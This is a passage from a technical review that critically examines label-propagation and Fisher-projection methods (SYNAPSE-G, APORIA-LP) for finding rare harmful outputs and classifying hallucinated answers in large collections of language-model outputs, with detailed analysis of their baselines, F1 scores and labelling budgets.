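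The algorithm that picks the seeds comes from *Less is More* (Tavakkol, Springer and colleagues, 2025). It addresses the known tendency of language models to write many variations of the typical case and few unusual ones when generating synthetic text. Two synthetic texts count as neighbours if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The algorithm selects the text with the most neighbours, removes that text and its neighbours, and repeats until it has enough seeds. Coverage is the share of synthetic texts that are seeds or neighbours of a seed. A search finds the highest threshold that still reaches a target coverage.

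Tavakkol and colleagues first tested the pipeline on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They removed most of the positive sentences, leaving 3,308 out of 33,088 (10%), and used 100 synthetic positive sentences as seeds. Seeds chosen for coverage gave higher precision than random synthetic seeds at every level of recall, but the best F1 after one round was still below 0.6.

The other test used Measuring Hate Speech (MHS), a set of 39,565 social media comments. The rare class was comments that target transgender people, of which there were 2,598 (6.5%). The seeds came from 1,000 comments that Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) had generated with Llama 2 in *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*. Only 19 of those comments were about transgender people. The dataset's existing labels were used in place of a human checker.

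| Share of comments checked | Positives found | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (about 950) | 28.6% (about 743) | 78% |
| 5% (about 1,980) | 40.8% (about 1,060) | 54% |

The precision figures follow from the reported shares. A random sample of 950 comments would contain about 62 positives, so this is a large improvement over random sampling, using only 19 synthetic examples. But the yield quickly fell to about 31% in the next 1,030 or so comments, and nearly 60% of all positives had still not been found at the end.

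The class definition probably made the task easier. A comment counted as positive if at least one annotator marked it as targeting transgender people, whatever its hate speech score. Membership in the class therefore depended partly on topic, which embeddings capture well. Topic is less helpful for distinguishing refusals from harmful answers, because the two often share a topic.

It is also hard to tell how much the graph contributes. In the abstract, Tavakkol and colleagues claim that SYNAPSE-G outperforms nearest-neighbour search, but their experiments include no baseline of that name. The closest is a simpler version of their method, which repeatedly checks the texts most similar to the known positives. On SST2, full propagation found many more positives for the same number of checks, but they report this only as curves, without exact numbers. Part of the gap may come from the simpler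 version's similarity threshold, which stops the search once no unchecked text is similar enough to a known positive. An ordinary nearest-neighbour search could continue to less similar texts.

On MHS, the baseline was a logistic regression classifier, retrained after each round and used to pick the next candidates. It started with 19 real negatives, which SYNAPSE-G didn't have. When the classifier could score only some of the comments in each round, it had to score 8,000, a fifth of the collection, to match SYNAPSE-G. When it could score all of them, it found more positives than SYNAPSE-G. Tavakkol and colleagues have in mind collections of billions of posts, where scoring everything takes a lot of compute. An evaluator who has 300,000 outputs with embeddings already computed can score them all with logistic regression in seconds, so this evidence favors the simple classifier for that job.

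Finding positives quickly also doesn't guarantee a good classifier. Rostami and Goodwin (2026), in *FunnelAL*, searched for rare classes of images by first narrowing the collection to images similar to known positives. On 2.15 million photographs of plants and animals, a variant that always picked the most likely positives found positives slightly faster than the original method, but its classifier was worse over the course of the search. Methods that looked for borderline cases across the whole collection ended up with better classifiers than both. SYNAPSE-G also picks the most likely positives, and its published results measure only the search, not the classifier it is meant to train.

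SYNAPSE-G differs from GLPE mainly in how it handles wrong scores. In GLPE, a wrong score becomes a wrong label in the training data, and nobody looks at it again. SYNAPSE-G has someone read each text it selects, so a wrong score there only means reading a text that turns out to be harmless. This makes SYNAPSE-G much safer for the selected texts, at least if the checker is reliable. But nobody reads the texts with low scores, and treating them all as negative would mislabel 1,538 comments in the MHS experiment.

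In an earlier experiment, Brangbour, Bruneau and colleagues (2022) used propagation only to choose which texts to annotate, because they expected its predictions to strongly favour the majority class. *Cold Start Active Learning Strategies in the Context of Imbalanced Classification* describes their search for eyewitness reports of flooding in 10,000 tweets from the time of Hurricane Harvey, about 6% of which were relevant. They asked for labels where the model was most uncertain, either because the classes overlapped or because no labelled tweet was nearby. SYNAPSE-G selects texts near known positives, whereas this rule can also lead annotators to parts of the collection that nobody has looked at. The test was weak because the labels for most of the tweets came from another classifier, which had an F1 of 0.74.

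### Valid and diverse seeds

Tavakkol and colleagues also analysed how the quality of the synthetic seeds affects the search. Their model covers a single round on a graph where every text has d neighbours. They assume that no two seeds are neighbours and that no text has more than two seeds as neighbours. Validity, p, is the share of seeds that belong to the rare class. Diversity, h, is the number of distinct texts among the valid seeds and their neighbours, divided by the number of valid seeds. It is highest, at d + 1, when no two valid seeds share a neighbour. A text next to one valid seed is positive with probability q₁, and a text next to two is positive with a higher probability, q₂.

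If the checker looks at all the seeds and all the neighbours of valid seeds, the expected precision is

(s₊ + q₁n₁ + q₂n₂) / (s + n₁ + n₂)

where s is the number of seeds, s₊ = ps is the number of valid ones, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of other texts next to one and two valid seeds. For example, take 100 seeds, d = 10, q₁ = 0.3 and q₂ = 0.51, the value for two seeds that act independently.

| Seeds | n₁ | n₂ | Checked | Expected positives | Precision |
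|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 valid, no shared neighbours | 800 | 0 | 900 | 320 | 36% |
| 80 valid, many shared neighbours | 160 | 320 | 580 | 291 | 50% |
| 40 valid, no shared neighbours | 400 | 0 | 500 | 160 | 32% |

Higher validity improves both precision and recall. More diversity improves recall, because the seeds reach more texts, but it usually lowers precision, because fewer texts are supported by two valid seeds. Diversity improves precision as well only when validity is below (2q₁ − q₂) / (1 + (q₂ − q₁)d). In this example that threshold is just 2.9%, so validity would rarely be below it unless nearly all neighbours of valid seeds were positive.

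The SST2 result, where diverse seeds gave better precision, doesn't contradict this, because Tavakkol and colleagues compared precision at equal recall, while the theorem fixes the number of seeds and lets recall change. More important for safety, the theorem uses the same q₁ for every seed and measures diversity by how many texts the seeds reach, not how many kinds of positive. A set of seeds can therefore score well on both validity and diversity and still miss an entire type of failure.

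### Failures that nobody imagined

Suppose an evaluator asks a language model for examples of unsafe answers and gets instructions for weapons, malware and fraud. If the tested model's worst failure is encouraging users' delusions, none of these seeds resemble it. Propagation could reach those answers only through a chain of similar texts, and the checker would see correctly identified weapons and malware cases and no sign that anything was missing. Choosing seeds for coverage doesn't solve this, because the seeds still come from the examples the language model wrote. It can even make the problem worse, because the target coverage in the SST2 experiment was 50%, and the synthetic texts left uncovered are typically the outliers, where an unusual kind of failure would be.

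Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, measured this kind of blind spot with real texts. They also used MHS, but their rare class was hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the comments. Their classifier started from 50 positive and 50 negative comments and received 1,000 more labels over ten rounds. In the biased condition, all 50 positives targeted Muslims. They then measured how much of the test set's hate speech against other religious groups the final classifier found, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

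| How the next comments were chosen | Omitted groups found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 17% | 0.13 |
| Where the classifier was least sure | 2% | 0.06 |
| Least like the labelled comments | 55% | 0.16 |
| As above, balanced by predicted class | 12% | 0.14 |

Labelling the comments the classifier was least sure about worked worse than labelling random ones. The classifier had learned to recognise hate speech against Muslims but confidently classified other kinds as harmless, so this strategy rarely selected them. The best strategy trained a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones and chose the comments least like those already labelled. It found 101 new positives on average, 94 of them from the omitted groups. The variant in the last row of the table balances its selection between comments predicted to be positive and negative. Its F1 is almost the same, even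 though it finds less than a quarter as much of the omitted hate speech.

The effect depends on the task. In a similar test on AG News, where the initial positives were all world news and the omitted positives were sports news, every strategy except random sampling found 86% to 91% of the sports articles. Precision on MHS stayed below 0.2 throughout, so even the best strategy produced a poor classifier.

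Silcock and Löwe didn't test label propagation or synthetic seeds. But a method that always checks the texts closest to known positives has the weakness they describe, since it never selects texts it scores as unlikely positives. Synthetic seeds may also be more biased than real ones, because they depend on what the prompt's writer thinks to ask for and what the language model generates.

Wording the prompt carefully doesn't reliably fix this. In an example from Silcock and Löwe, "birth control" looks like a precise search term for news about contraception, but it mostly finds articles from a Catholic perspective. The evaluator can't search directly for the missing kinds of text without knowing what they are, and can't find this out from the seeds. Finding out requires labeling texts chosen without regard to the seeds, such as a random sample of the remaining unread outputs.

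## Sorting 300,000 factual answers into correct and hallucinated

Ricco and colleagues had a much easier problem than someone searching for rare harmful text. On the questions they analysed, the models answered wrongly about four times in five, so wrong answers were easy to find. They also propagated labels only among one model's answers to a single question, so the seeds and the unlabelled answers always had the same topic.

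### The questions and the labels

The questions come from 100 templates about events that recur every year, such as "Who won the Wimbledon men's singles title in [year]?" Others ask about Nobel Prizes, Formula 1 races, film awards and the G20 presidency. Each template appears once with 2020 and once with 2022. Ten models answered each question 150 times. The models have 7 to 32 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. Ricco and colleagues chose base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained to follow instructions. The sampling settings allowed plenty of variation, and the prompt asked for an extensive answer with added details.

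Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the answers into correct, hallucinated and unknown, using the question and the answer but no reference solution. The hallucinated category included false claims, fabricated information, contradictions and answers that missed the question. An answer that names the right champion but invents the score of the final gets the same label as one that names the wrong player or wanders off topic. Labelling all 300,000 answers cost about $176 and took about an hour, so an evaluator who trusts Claude's labels has little reason to propagate labels.

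Ricco and colleagues left out the 0.7% of answers that amounted to "I don't know". They also dropped every model-question pair with fewer than five correct or fewer than five hallucinated answers, because they needed several of each to measure distances. This removed 22.3% of the 2,000 pairs and left 231,473 answers. Among the remaining answers, the hallucinated share ranged from 66.4% for Phi-4 to 87.6% for Mistral 7B and averaged 80.9%.

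Ricco and colleagues conclude that the models know the facts and sometimes fail to retrieve them, because some correct answers remain in every combination. But five correct answers out of 150 are weak evidence of knowledge. Germany hosted the G7 summit in 2022, and a model that picked one of the seven member countries at random would be right about 21 times in 150. Some questions also have unusual correct answers. Organizers cancelled Wimbledon and the Eurovision Song Contest in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the correct answer is that nobody won. Propagation only requires correct and hallucinated answers to occupy different places in embedding space, whatever the cause of the errors.

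### Do correct answers cluster more tightly?

Ricco and colleagues expected correct answers to lie closer together than hallucinated ones. For example, every correct answer to the question of who won the 2020 Nobel Peace Prize has to name the World Food Programme, but a wrong answer can name anyone. One of the models answered with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Al Gore, who had won in 2007.

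To test this, they measured the distance between every two answers in a combination and sorted the distances into three sets: those between two correct answers (D_GG, where G stands for "genuine"), between two hallucinated answers (D_HH), and between a correct and a hallucinated answer (D_GH). With 30 correct and 120 hallucinated answers, the sets contain 435, 7,140 and 3,600 distances, respectively.

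They compared the first two sets using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the values in one set to turn it into the other. For two sets of equal size, it is enough to sort both and average the gaps between values of the same rank. The sets {2, 4} and {3, 3} have the same mean, but their Wasserstein distance is 1, because each value has to move by 1. The general formula is

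W(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ |F_μ⁻¹(t) − F_ν⁻¹(t)| dt

where F_μ⁻¹(t) is the value below which a share t of the first set lies, and F_ν⁻¹(t) is the same for the second.

Some difference between the sets would arise by chance even if correctness were unrelated to position. Ricco and colleagues estimated the size of this chance difference by shuffling the labels within each combination 100 times. The average Wasserstein distance was 1.02 for the real labels and 0.34 for the shuffled ones. The real value was higher than the shuffled average in 87.6% of combinations, though chance alone would produce this result in roughly half of them. By a stricter test, 65.4% of combinations differed significantly from the shuffled ones at the 5% level. That is far more than the 5% expected by chance, but about a third of the combinations showed no clear difference.

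The Wasserstein distance also has no sign, so it can show that the two classes differ in spread, but not that the correct answers are the tighter class. For that, Ricco and colleagues rely on the distances themselves, and report that correct answers tend to be closer to each other than to hallucinated ones. They also ran a rank test on the difference between D_GG and D_HH. Among the questions that a model mostly got wrong, the test found no significant difference for four of the ten models. The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore weaker for these questions, even though most answers in the full dataset are wrong.

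The differences are also small. The ratio 2D_GH / (D_GG + D_HH), which compares the average distance between classes with the average distance within them, was only 1.13, ranging from 1.08 for Gemma 2 9B to 1.21 for Yi 1.5 9B.

In a space with many dimensions, two classes can be well separated even when the ratio is this close to 1. For example, if the members of two classes scatter equally in all 384 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, two members of the same class are typically about 27.7 apart (√768). If the centers of the classes are 10 apart, members of different classes are typically about 29.5 apart (√868), only 6% more. But along the line that joins the centers, the classes are ten standard deviations apart and hardly overlap. The gap has little effect on the overall distances because most of each distance comes from scatter in the other 383 directions. Real answers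 don't scatter this evenly, but the example shows why it can help to look for a single direction that separates the classes.

### Reducing 384 numbers to one

Ricco and colleagues look for this direction with Fisher discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. It finds the direction along which the averages of two classes lie far apart relative to the spread within each class. Let μ_G and μ_H be the average embeddings of the correct and hallucinated seeds. The spread is summed up in a matrix, the within-class scatter:

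S_W = Σ_G (x − μ_G)(x − μ_G)ᵀ + Σ_H (x − μ_H)(x − μ_H)ᵀ

The first sum runs over the correct seeds and the second over the hallucinated ones. The Fisher direction is then

v ∝ (S_W + λI)⁻¹ (μ_G − μ_H)

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that the user chooses.

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, and the class averages differ by 2 in the first and by 1 in the second. If the scatter is 16 along the first and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them, then without λ the weights are 2/16 and 1/1. The second coordinate counts eight times as much, even though the averages differ less there, because the difference is larger relative to the scatter.

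The λ term is necessary because S_W has 384 rows and columns, and 100 seeds are too few to make it invertible. The term also reduces the influence of coordinates that happen to vary little among the seeds. In the example, λ = 1.2 changes the weights to 2/17.2 and 1/2.2, so the second coordinate counts only about four times as much as the first. Ricco and colleagues tried values of λ over six orders of magnitude and found that about 1.2 worked best for all ten models. They appear to have chosen it using the same answers they tested the method on, which would slightly inflate the results.

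After projection onto the Fisher direction, the average ratio of between-class to within-class distances rose from 1.13 to 7.26. Much of this increase is probably an artefact, because Ricco and colleagues seem to have calculated the ratio from the same answers they used to find the direction. With 384 coordinates and at most 150 answers per combination, some direction nearly always separates the two classes, even if the labels are random. If the projected values in each class were normally distributed, a ratio of 7.26 would put the centers about eight standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them would misclassify almost no answers. But the method got about 13% wrong on answers not used to find the direction.

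### From one number to a label

The procedure that assigns the labels is called APORIA-LP. It works as follows:

1. Project the seeds and the new answer onto v, which turns each embedding x into a single number, z = vᵀx.
2. List the distances from the new answer to the correct seeds (Δ_G) and to the hallucinated seeds (Δ_H).
3. Calculate the Wasserstein distance between Δ_G and the distances among the correct seeds themselves (Δ_GG). Do the same for Δ_H and the distances among the hallucinated seeds (Δ_HH).
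4. Give the answer the class with the smaller Wasserstein distance. It counts as hallucinated if W(Δ_GG, Δ_G) > W(Δ_HH, Δ_H).

A member of a class should lie about as far from the other members as they lie from each other. Suppose three correct seeds have projected values 0, 1 and 2, and three hallucinated seeds have projected values 5, 7 and 9. The distances between pairs of correct seeds are 1, 1 and 2, and the distances between pairs of hallucinated seeds are 2, 2 and 4.

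| New answer at | Discrepancy with correct seeds | Discrepancy with hallucinated seeds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | Correct |
| 3.5 | 1.17 | 1.17 | Tie |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.00 | Hallucinated |

An answer at 4 is halfway between the class averages of 1 and 7, so a rule based on the nearest average would produce a tie. The Wasserstein rule moves the boundary to 3.5 because the hallucinated seeds are more spread out.

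This classifier is fitted to the seeds alone, so it labels each answer without using the other unlabelled answers. Ricco and colleagues call it supervised and note that it resembles ordinary linear discriminant classification.

Ricco and colleagues made 20 random splits for each combination of model and question, using two thirds of the answers (about 100) as seeds and the rest (about 50) for testing. In a lay summary for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they say the method starts from a few human-checked answers, but in the experiment Claude's labels served as both the seeds and the standard for judging the results.

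| Model | Distance ratio before projection | Distance ratio after projection | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.09 | 7.45 | 86.8 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.12 | 9.44 | 90.9 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.11 | 7.71 | 89.1 | 92.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.08 | 6.51 | 86.1 | 91.5 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 1.21 | 9.53 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 1.09 | 5.29 | 82.7 | 86.9 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1.19 | 5.82 | 85.2 | 84.0 |
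| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.15 | 6.16 | 85.0 | 88.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.11 | 7.46 | 88.3 | 93.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.17 | 7.25 | 85.5 | 89.1 |
| Average | 1.13 | 7.26 | 87.2 | 90.7 |

The average accuracy was 87.2%, whereas labeling every answer as hallucinated would have been 80.9% accurate. The average F1 was 90.7%, but F1 was below 90% for four of the ten models, so the abstract's claim of F1 scores above 90% across ten models is true only of the average. Answers from larger models weren't easier to classify. Results also varied between questions, most of all for Phi-4, whose F1 had a standard deviation of 16.8 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for Yi.

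The method classified hallucinated answers more decisively than correct ones. Ricco and colleagues measure this with a margin, W(Δ_HH, Δ_H) − W(Δ_GG, Δ_G), which is positive when the rule labels an answer correct and negative when it labels it hallucinated. The average margin was −0.7 for hallucinated answers but only 0.2 for correct ones. For correct answers, the average was −0.1 for Mistral 7B and about zero for both Gemma models, so the rule probably labelled many of these models' correct answers as hallucinated. Under this rule, a negative margin means that the hallucinated class is the better fit, although in their appendix Ricco and colleagues interpret the negative margins to mean that hallucinated answers lie closer to the correct cluster than to their own.

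### Which steps matter

Ricco and colleagues tested the Fisher direction against three other ways to reduce the number of dimensions:

- Whitened principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the answers vary most and rescales them to equal spread.
- UMAP is a nonlinear method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and researchers often use it to draw maps of data.
- Random projection picks its directions at random.

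With between 1 and 15 dimensions tried for each method, the best accuracy was 74.1% for whitened PCA, 73.9% for UMAP and 71.2% for random projections, compared with 86.9% for the Fisher direction. None of these three methods uses the labels to choose its directions, so the comparison mainly shows that the labels help. It doesn't show that the Fisher direction is better than other methods that use labels.

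A second, more informative comparison replaces the Wasserstein rule with standard classifiers, which all use the labels, and runs each on both the projected values and the full embeddings.

| Classifier | Accuracy / F1 (%) on the Fisher projection | Accuracy / F1 (%) on all 384 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein rule | 87.0 / 90.5 | 72.7 / 79.9 |
| Nearest class average | 86.0 / 89.7 | 80.1 / 84.9 |
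| Linear regression | 88.3 / 91.4 | 87.8 / 91.1 |
| Support vector machine | 88.0 / 91.3 | 83.0 / 87.7 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 88.0 / 91.3 | 86.6 / 89.6 |

The Wasserstein rule doesn't improve accuracy. Three of the four standard classifiers did slightly better on the projected values, and Ricco and colleagues concede that the rule is secondary to the projection. They argue that it makes the decisions easier to interpret, because it ties each label to the spread of the classes. The separate projection step isn't needed for accuracy either. Linear regression on the full embeddings scored 87.8%, slightly more than the complete procedure. This is expected, because a regression that predicts which of two classes an item belongs to finds the same direction as Fisher's method, apart from the λ term. An evaluator can therefore get the same result with a few lines of standard code.

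Without any projection, the majority label among an answer's five nearest seeds was right 86.6% of the time. Distances averaged over all pairs hardly distinguish the classes, but the shortest distances do, and a nearest-neighbour graph uses those. The graph algorithm therefore looks promising on this data, although Ricco and colleagues didn't run it. With about 100 seeds for every 50 unlabelled answers, the scores would be unlikely to flatten out.

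Some methods for detecting hallucinations need no seeds. SelfCheckGPT checks whether a model's other answers to the same question support or contradict a given answer. Ricco and colleagues ran it on their data, using ten other answers as evidence each time, and it reached an accuracy of 82.0% and an F1 of 89.8%. With its labels, their own method scored about five points higher in accuracy and less than one point higher in F1. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, reached 78.5% accuracy. INSIDE reached 71.0%, but the test was unfair because it used sentence embeddings in place of the model's internal states, which INSIDE normally uses. Ricco and colleagues warn that the tasks differ too much for a strict ranking.

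### Other encoders, other questions

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, used one encoder and one kind of question, and left open whether a direction that works for one question also works for another. The May 2026 version, which Ricco and colleagues presented at ICML, adds evidence on all three points.

The choice of encoder made little difference. Three alternatives gave F1 scores between 86.3% and 87.4%, compared with 86.1% for the original encoder. The original scored 90.7% in the main results, so this comparison evidently used a different set-up. All four encoders belong to the same family of sentence models.

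It is less clear what the Fisher direction captures. To test whether it depends on wording, Ricco and colleagues reduced the words in every answer to their stems, so that "answered" and "answers" both became "answer". Accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 87.0%, and they conclude that the method responds to meaning. But stemming leaves most names recognizable, and for these questions the name largely determines whether an answer is correct. For the 2020 Peace Prize, the direction may do little more than separate answers that mention the World Food Programme from those that don't. In that case, a simple text search could be about as accurate, though it would miss invented details in answers with the right name.

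The direction could also partly separate relevant answers from rambling ones, since Claude's hallucinated category included answers that missed the question. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It uses synthetic data in which correctness, confidence, relevance, coherence and completeness vary separately, and reports that different geometric statistics capture different types of hallucination. But those statistics describe a model's internal states, so the finding may not apply to sentence embeddings.

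The second data set contains 89,550 answers to 199 questions from CoQA, a collection of conversational questions with reference answers. Three older models, OPT 6.7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, each answered every question 150 times. On this data, APORIA-LP reached an average accuracy of 98.1% and an F1 of 97.1%.

These scores are weaker evidence of factual accuracy than they seem. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer, so the classifier only had to reproduce a comparison of wording. CoQA answers are also short, and the sampling settings allowed much less variation than in the main experiment, so many test answers were probably identical to one of the seeds. Ricco and colleagues have released both data sets, so others can check how often this happened.

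The clearest new result is that the directions are specific to each question. Ricco and colleagues compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.058 for different questions to the same model. Two random directions in 384 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.05 of zero, so the directions for different questions have almost nothing in common. The average for the same question put to different models was also low, at 0.145. Ricco and colleagues didn't report how accurately a direction from one question classifies the answers to another, but similarities this low make high accuracy unlikely. An evaluator who adds a question should therefore expect to label new seeds for it, and probably a separate set for each model.

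## How many labels the hallucination experiment needed, and what its scores mean

Ricco and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method can classify large collections of answers "from as few as 30–50 annotations" with F1 scores above 90%. These two figures come from different experiments. The average F1 of 90.7% required about 100 labels per set, where a set is the answers, usually about 150, that one model gave to one question. With 30 to 50 labels per set, the average F1 was between 87.9% and 89.7%. Those 30 to 50 labels also cover only one set, and the experiment had more than 1,500.

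### The learning curve

To find out how many labels the method needs, Ricco and colleagues kept a third of each set for testing and trained the classifier on 5 to 100 of the other answers, in steps of 5. For the smaller training sets, they averaged over ten random draws. The results below are scored against Claude's labels and averaged over all models and questions.

| Labels per set | F1 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
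|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| 10 | 77.9 | 74.6 |
| 15 | 83.1 | 78.6 |
| 20 | 85.7 | 81.1 |
| 25 | 87.0 | 82.6 |
| 30 | 87.9 | 83.7 |
| 50 | 89.7 | 85.9 |
| 75 | 90.3 | 86.8 |
| 100 | 90.5 | 87.0 |

Going from 5 labels to 30 raises F1 by about 25 points, but going from 30 to 100 adds less than 3. The paper describes diminishing returns after about 30 labels and near saturation at 50 to 60, although Ricco and colleagues put saturation at 30 to 50 in their conference slides. Phi-4 was the exception and improved more gradually. Going from 30 labels to 100 still cuts the error rate by a fifth, from 16.3% to 13.0%.

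Calling every answer hallucinated would be correct 80.9% of the time, and the classifier needs about 20 labels per set to match that. With 30 labels it is 2.8 percentage points better, and with 50 it is 5 points better.

Accuracy also differs a lot between sets. With 30 labels, its standard deviation is 9.1 points, so a set one standard deviation below the average scores about 75%. An evaluator can't tell which sets have low accuracy without labelling extra answers in each one.

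The number of labels needed also depends on the task. On the conversational questions from CoQA, where the answers are short and the labels came from a comparison of wording, accuracy was 91.0% with 10 labels per set and 96.1% with 30. F1 reached 90% with 15 labels on CoQA and about 75 in the main experiment. Ricco and colleagues compare about 10 labels with about 75, but their figure for CoQA refers to accuracy, which never reached 90% in the main experiment. The 75 labels reported in their appendix are well above the 30 to 50 in the abstract.

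### A separate budget for every question

Thirty labels are 20% of a set of 150 answers, so each human label yields only four propagated labels on average. With 50 human labels, the average falls to two, and with 100 it falls to 0.5.

The directions that separate correct from hallucinated answers have little in common across questions or models, so every set needs its own seeds. Ricco and colleagues started with 2,000 sets and dropped 22.3% of them, which leaves about 1,554. The totals follow by multiplication:

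| Labels per set | Labels in total | Reading time at one minute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 46,600 | 780 hours |
| 50 | about 77,700 | 1,300 hours |
| 100 | about 155,000 | 2,600 hours |

Even the smallest of these budgets would take nearly five months of full-time reading. The two doctoral students who checked Claude's labels read 1,000 answers, less than one per set. At 30 labels per set, 1,000 labels would cover 33 sets, or about 5,000 of the 300,000 answers.

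SelfCheckGPT needs no labels. On this data, its F1 (89.8%) is about the same as the propagation method's with 50 labels per set, and its accuracy (82.0%) is about the same as that method's with 20 to 25. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the first 20 or so labels add little to what an evaluator could get without any.

### What an F1 of 90.7% is worth

Ricco and colleagues don't state which class their F1 refers to, but it must be the hallucinated one. F1 equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors), where hits are the members of the chosen class that the method labels correctly. Only 12.4% of Mistral 7B's answers are correct, and the method mislabels 13.2% of all the model's answers. Even if the method found every correct answer, F1 for the correct class would be only about 24.8 / (24.8 + 13.2) = 65%, far below the reported 92.1%. The data coding also fits this reading, since their project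 page codes correct answers as 0 and hallucinated ones as 1, and common software calculates F1 for the class coded 1 by default.

Hallucinated answers are the common class here, so a high F1 is easy to get. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives a general formula that shows how easy:

F1 = 2 / (1/a + 1/ρ), with ρ = ap / (ap + (1 − b)(1 − p))

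In this experiment, p is the share of answers that are hallucinated, a is the share of hallucinated answers that the method finds, b is the share of correct answers that it labels as correct, and ρ is the method's precision. A rule that labels every answer as hallucinated has a = 1 and b = 0, so its precision is p and its F1 is 2p / (1 + p).

The columns headed "rule" show the scores of a baseline rule that labels every output as hallucinated. Ricco and colleagues don't report these scores, but they follow from the hallucination rates the paper gives for each model.

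| Model | Accuracy (%), rule | Accuracy (%), method | F1 (%), rule | F1 (%), method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.6 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 84.8 | 90.9 | 91.8 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.4 | 89.1 | 89.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.9 | 86.1 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 86.9 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 95.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 73.4 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 86.9 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 66.4 | 85.2 | 79.8 | 84.0 |
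| Qwen 2.5 14B | 78.0 | 85.0 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86.3 | 88.3 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 78.5 | 85.5 | 88.0 | 89.1 |
| Average | 80.9 | 87.2 | 89.3 | 90.7 |

On average, about 100 labels per set improve F1 by only 1.4 points over a rule that needs no labels. The rule has the higher F1 for Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and also the higher accuracy for Mistral.

The calculated F1 baseline is slightly too high because the table applies the formula to each model's average hallucination rate, while Ricco and colleagues averaged F1 over questions. If a model hallucinates 60% of the time on one question and 90% on another, the rule's F1 scores are 75.0% and 94.7%, which average 84.9%. Applying the formula to the average rate of 75% gives 85.7%. Based on the reported spread between questions, the correction is roughly 0.2 points for Mistral, 2.4 for Phi-4 and 0.7 on average, which lowers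 the average baseline to about 88.6%. The method's F1 is still below that baseline with 30 labels, at 87.9%, and about a point above it with 50.

A classifier can have a lower F1 than this rule and still be much more useful to someone who wants to know which answers to trust. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on metrics for LLM judges, criticizes F1 for ignoring true negatives, which in this experiment are correct answers that the method recognizes as correct. The rule has no true negatives, and this lowers its F1 only by lowering its precision.

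That reader most needs to know what share of correct answers the method recognizes. Ricco and colleagues don't report this share, and the averages they do report are too coarse to recover it. For example, Mistral's accuracy of 86.8% and F1 of 92.1% imply that the method recognizes about 79% of the correct answers. If F1 were a quarter of a point higher, a difference that averaging over questions could easily hide, the implied share would be 57%.

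Accuracy shows more clearly than F1 where the method helps, because a ranking by F1 mostly reflects how often each model hallucinates. F1 is below 90% for Phi-4, SOLAR and both Qwen models, yet these are four of the five or so models where the method improves most on the rule, by 7 to 19 points of accuracy. Phi-4 has the lowest F1 and the largest improvement, with the method removing more than half of the rule's errors. Mistral and the two Gemma models all have an F1 above 90%, but the method changes their accuracy by only −0.8 to +2.0 points.

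Even the accuracy comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. An evaluator who has labelled 100 answers in a set knows which class is more common there, so for the sets that are mostly correct answers, the obvious baseline is to call every answer correct. This would raise the baseline most for Phi-4, whose hallucination rate varies most between questions.

### Seeds from both classes

The experiment also relied on labels that an evaluator wouldn't have at the start. Ricco and colleagues needed Claude's labels for all the answers to drop the sets with fewer than five answers in either class, and to stratify the main splits so that the training and test answers contained the two classes in the same proportions.

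An evaluator who draws seeds at random may find no correct answers. At Mistral's hallucination rate of 87.6%, the probability that five random seeds include no correct answers is 0.876⁵, or about 52%. With 30 seeds, the probability is about 2%. But the method compares distances between seeds of the same class, so it needs at least two seeds from each class. At the same hallucination rate, 30 random seeds include fewer than two correct answers about 10% of the time.

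These figures are for a typical Mistral question. A set of 150 answers with five correct ones has just enough correct answers to stay in the experiment, and a random sample of 30 contains none of them about 32% of the time. For a sample of 50, the figure is about 13%. Ricco and colleagues drew the smaller training sets for the learning curve at random, but they don't say what they did when a draw contained only one class. If they excluded or repeated such draws, the scores for small budgets are too high.

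The dropped sets had at most four answers in the smaller class, so giving every answer the more common label would be right at least 97% of the time in a full set. An evaluator who only wants high accuracy could therefore ignore these sets. But seeds are hardest to find in them, which is a problem if the few exceptions matter, as rare failures do in a safety evaluation. The filter removed 41.5% of the questions for Yi 1.5 9B, the model with the best scores, and only 12% for SOLAR, which had the lowest accuracy.

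### From human judgement to Claude to propagated label

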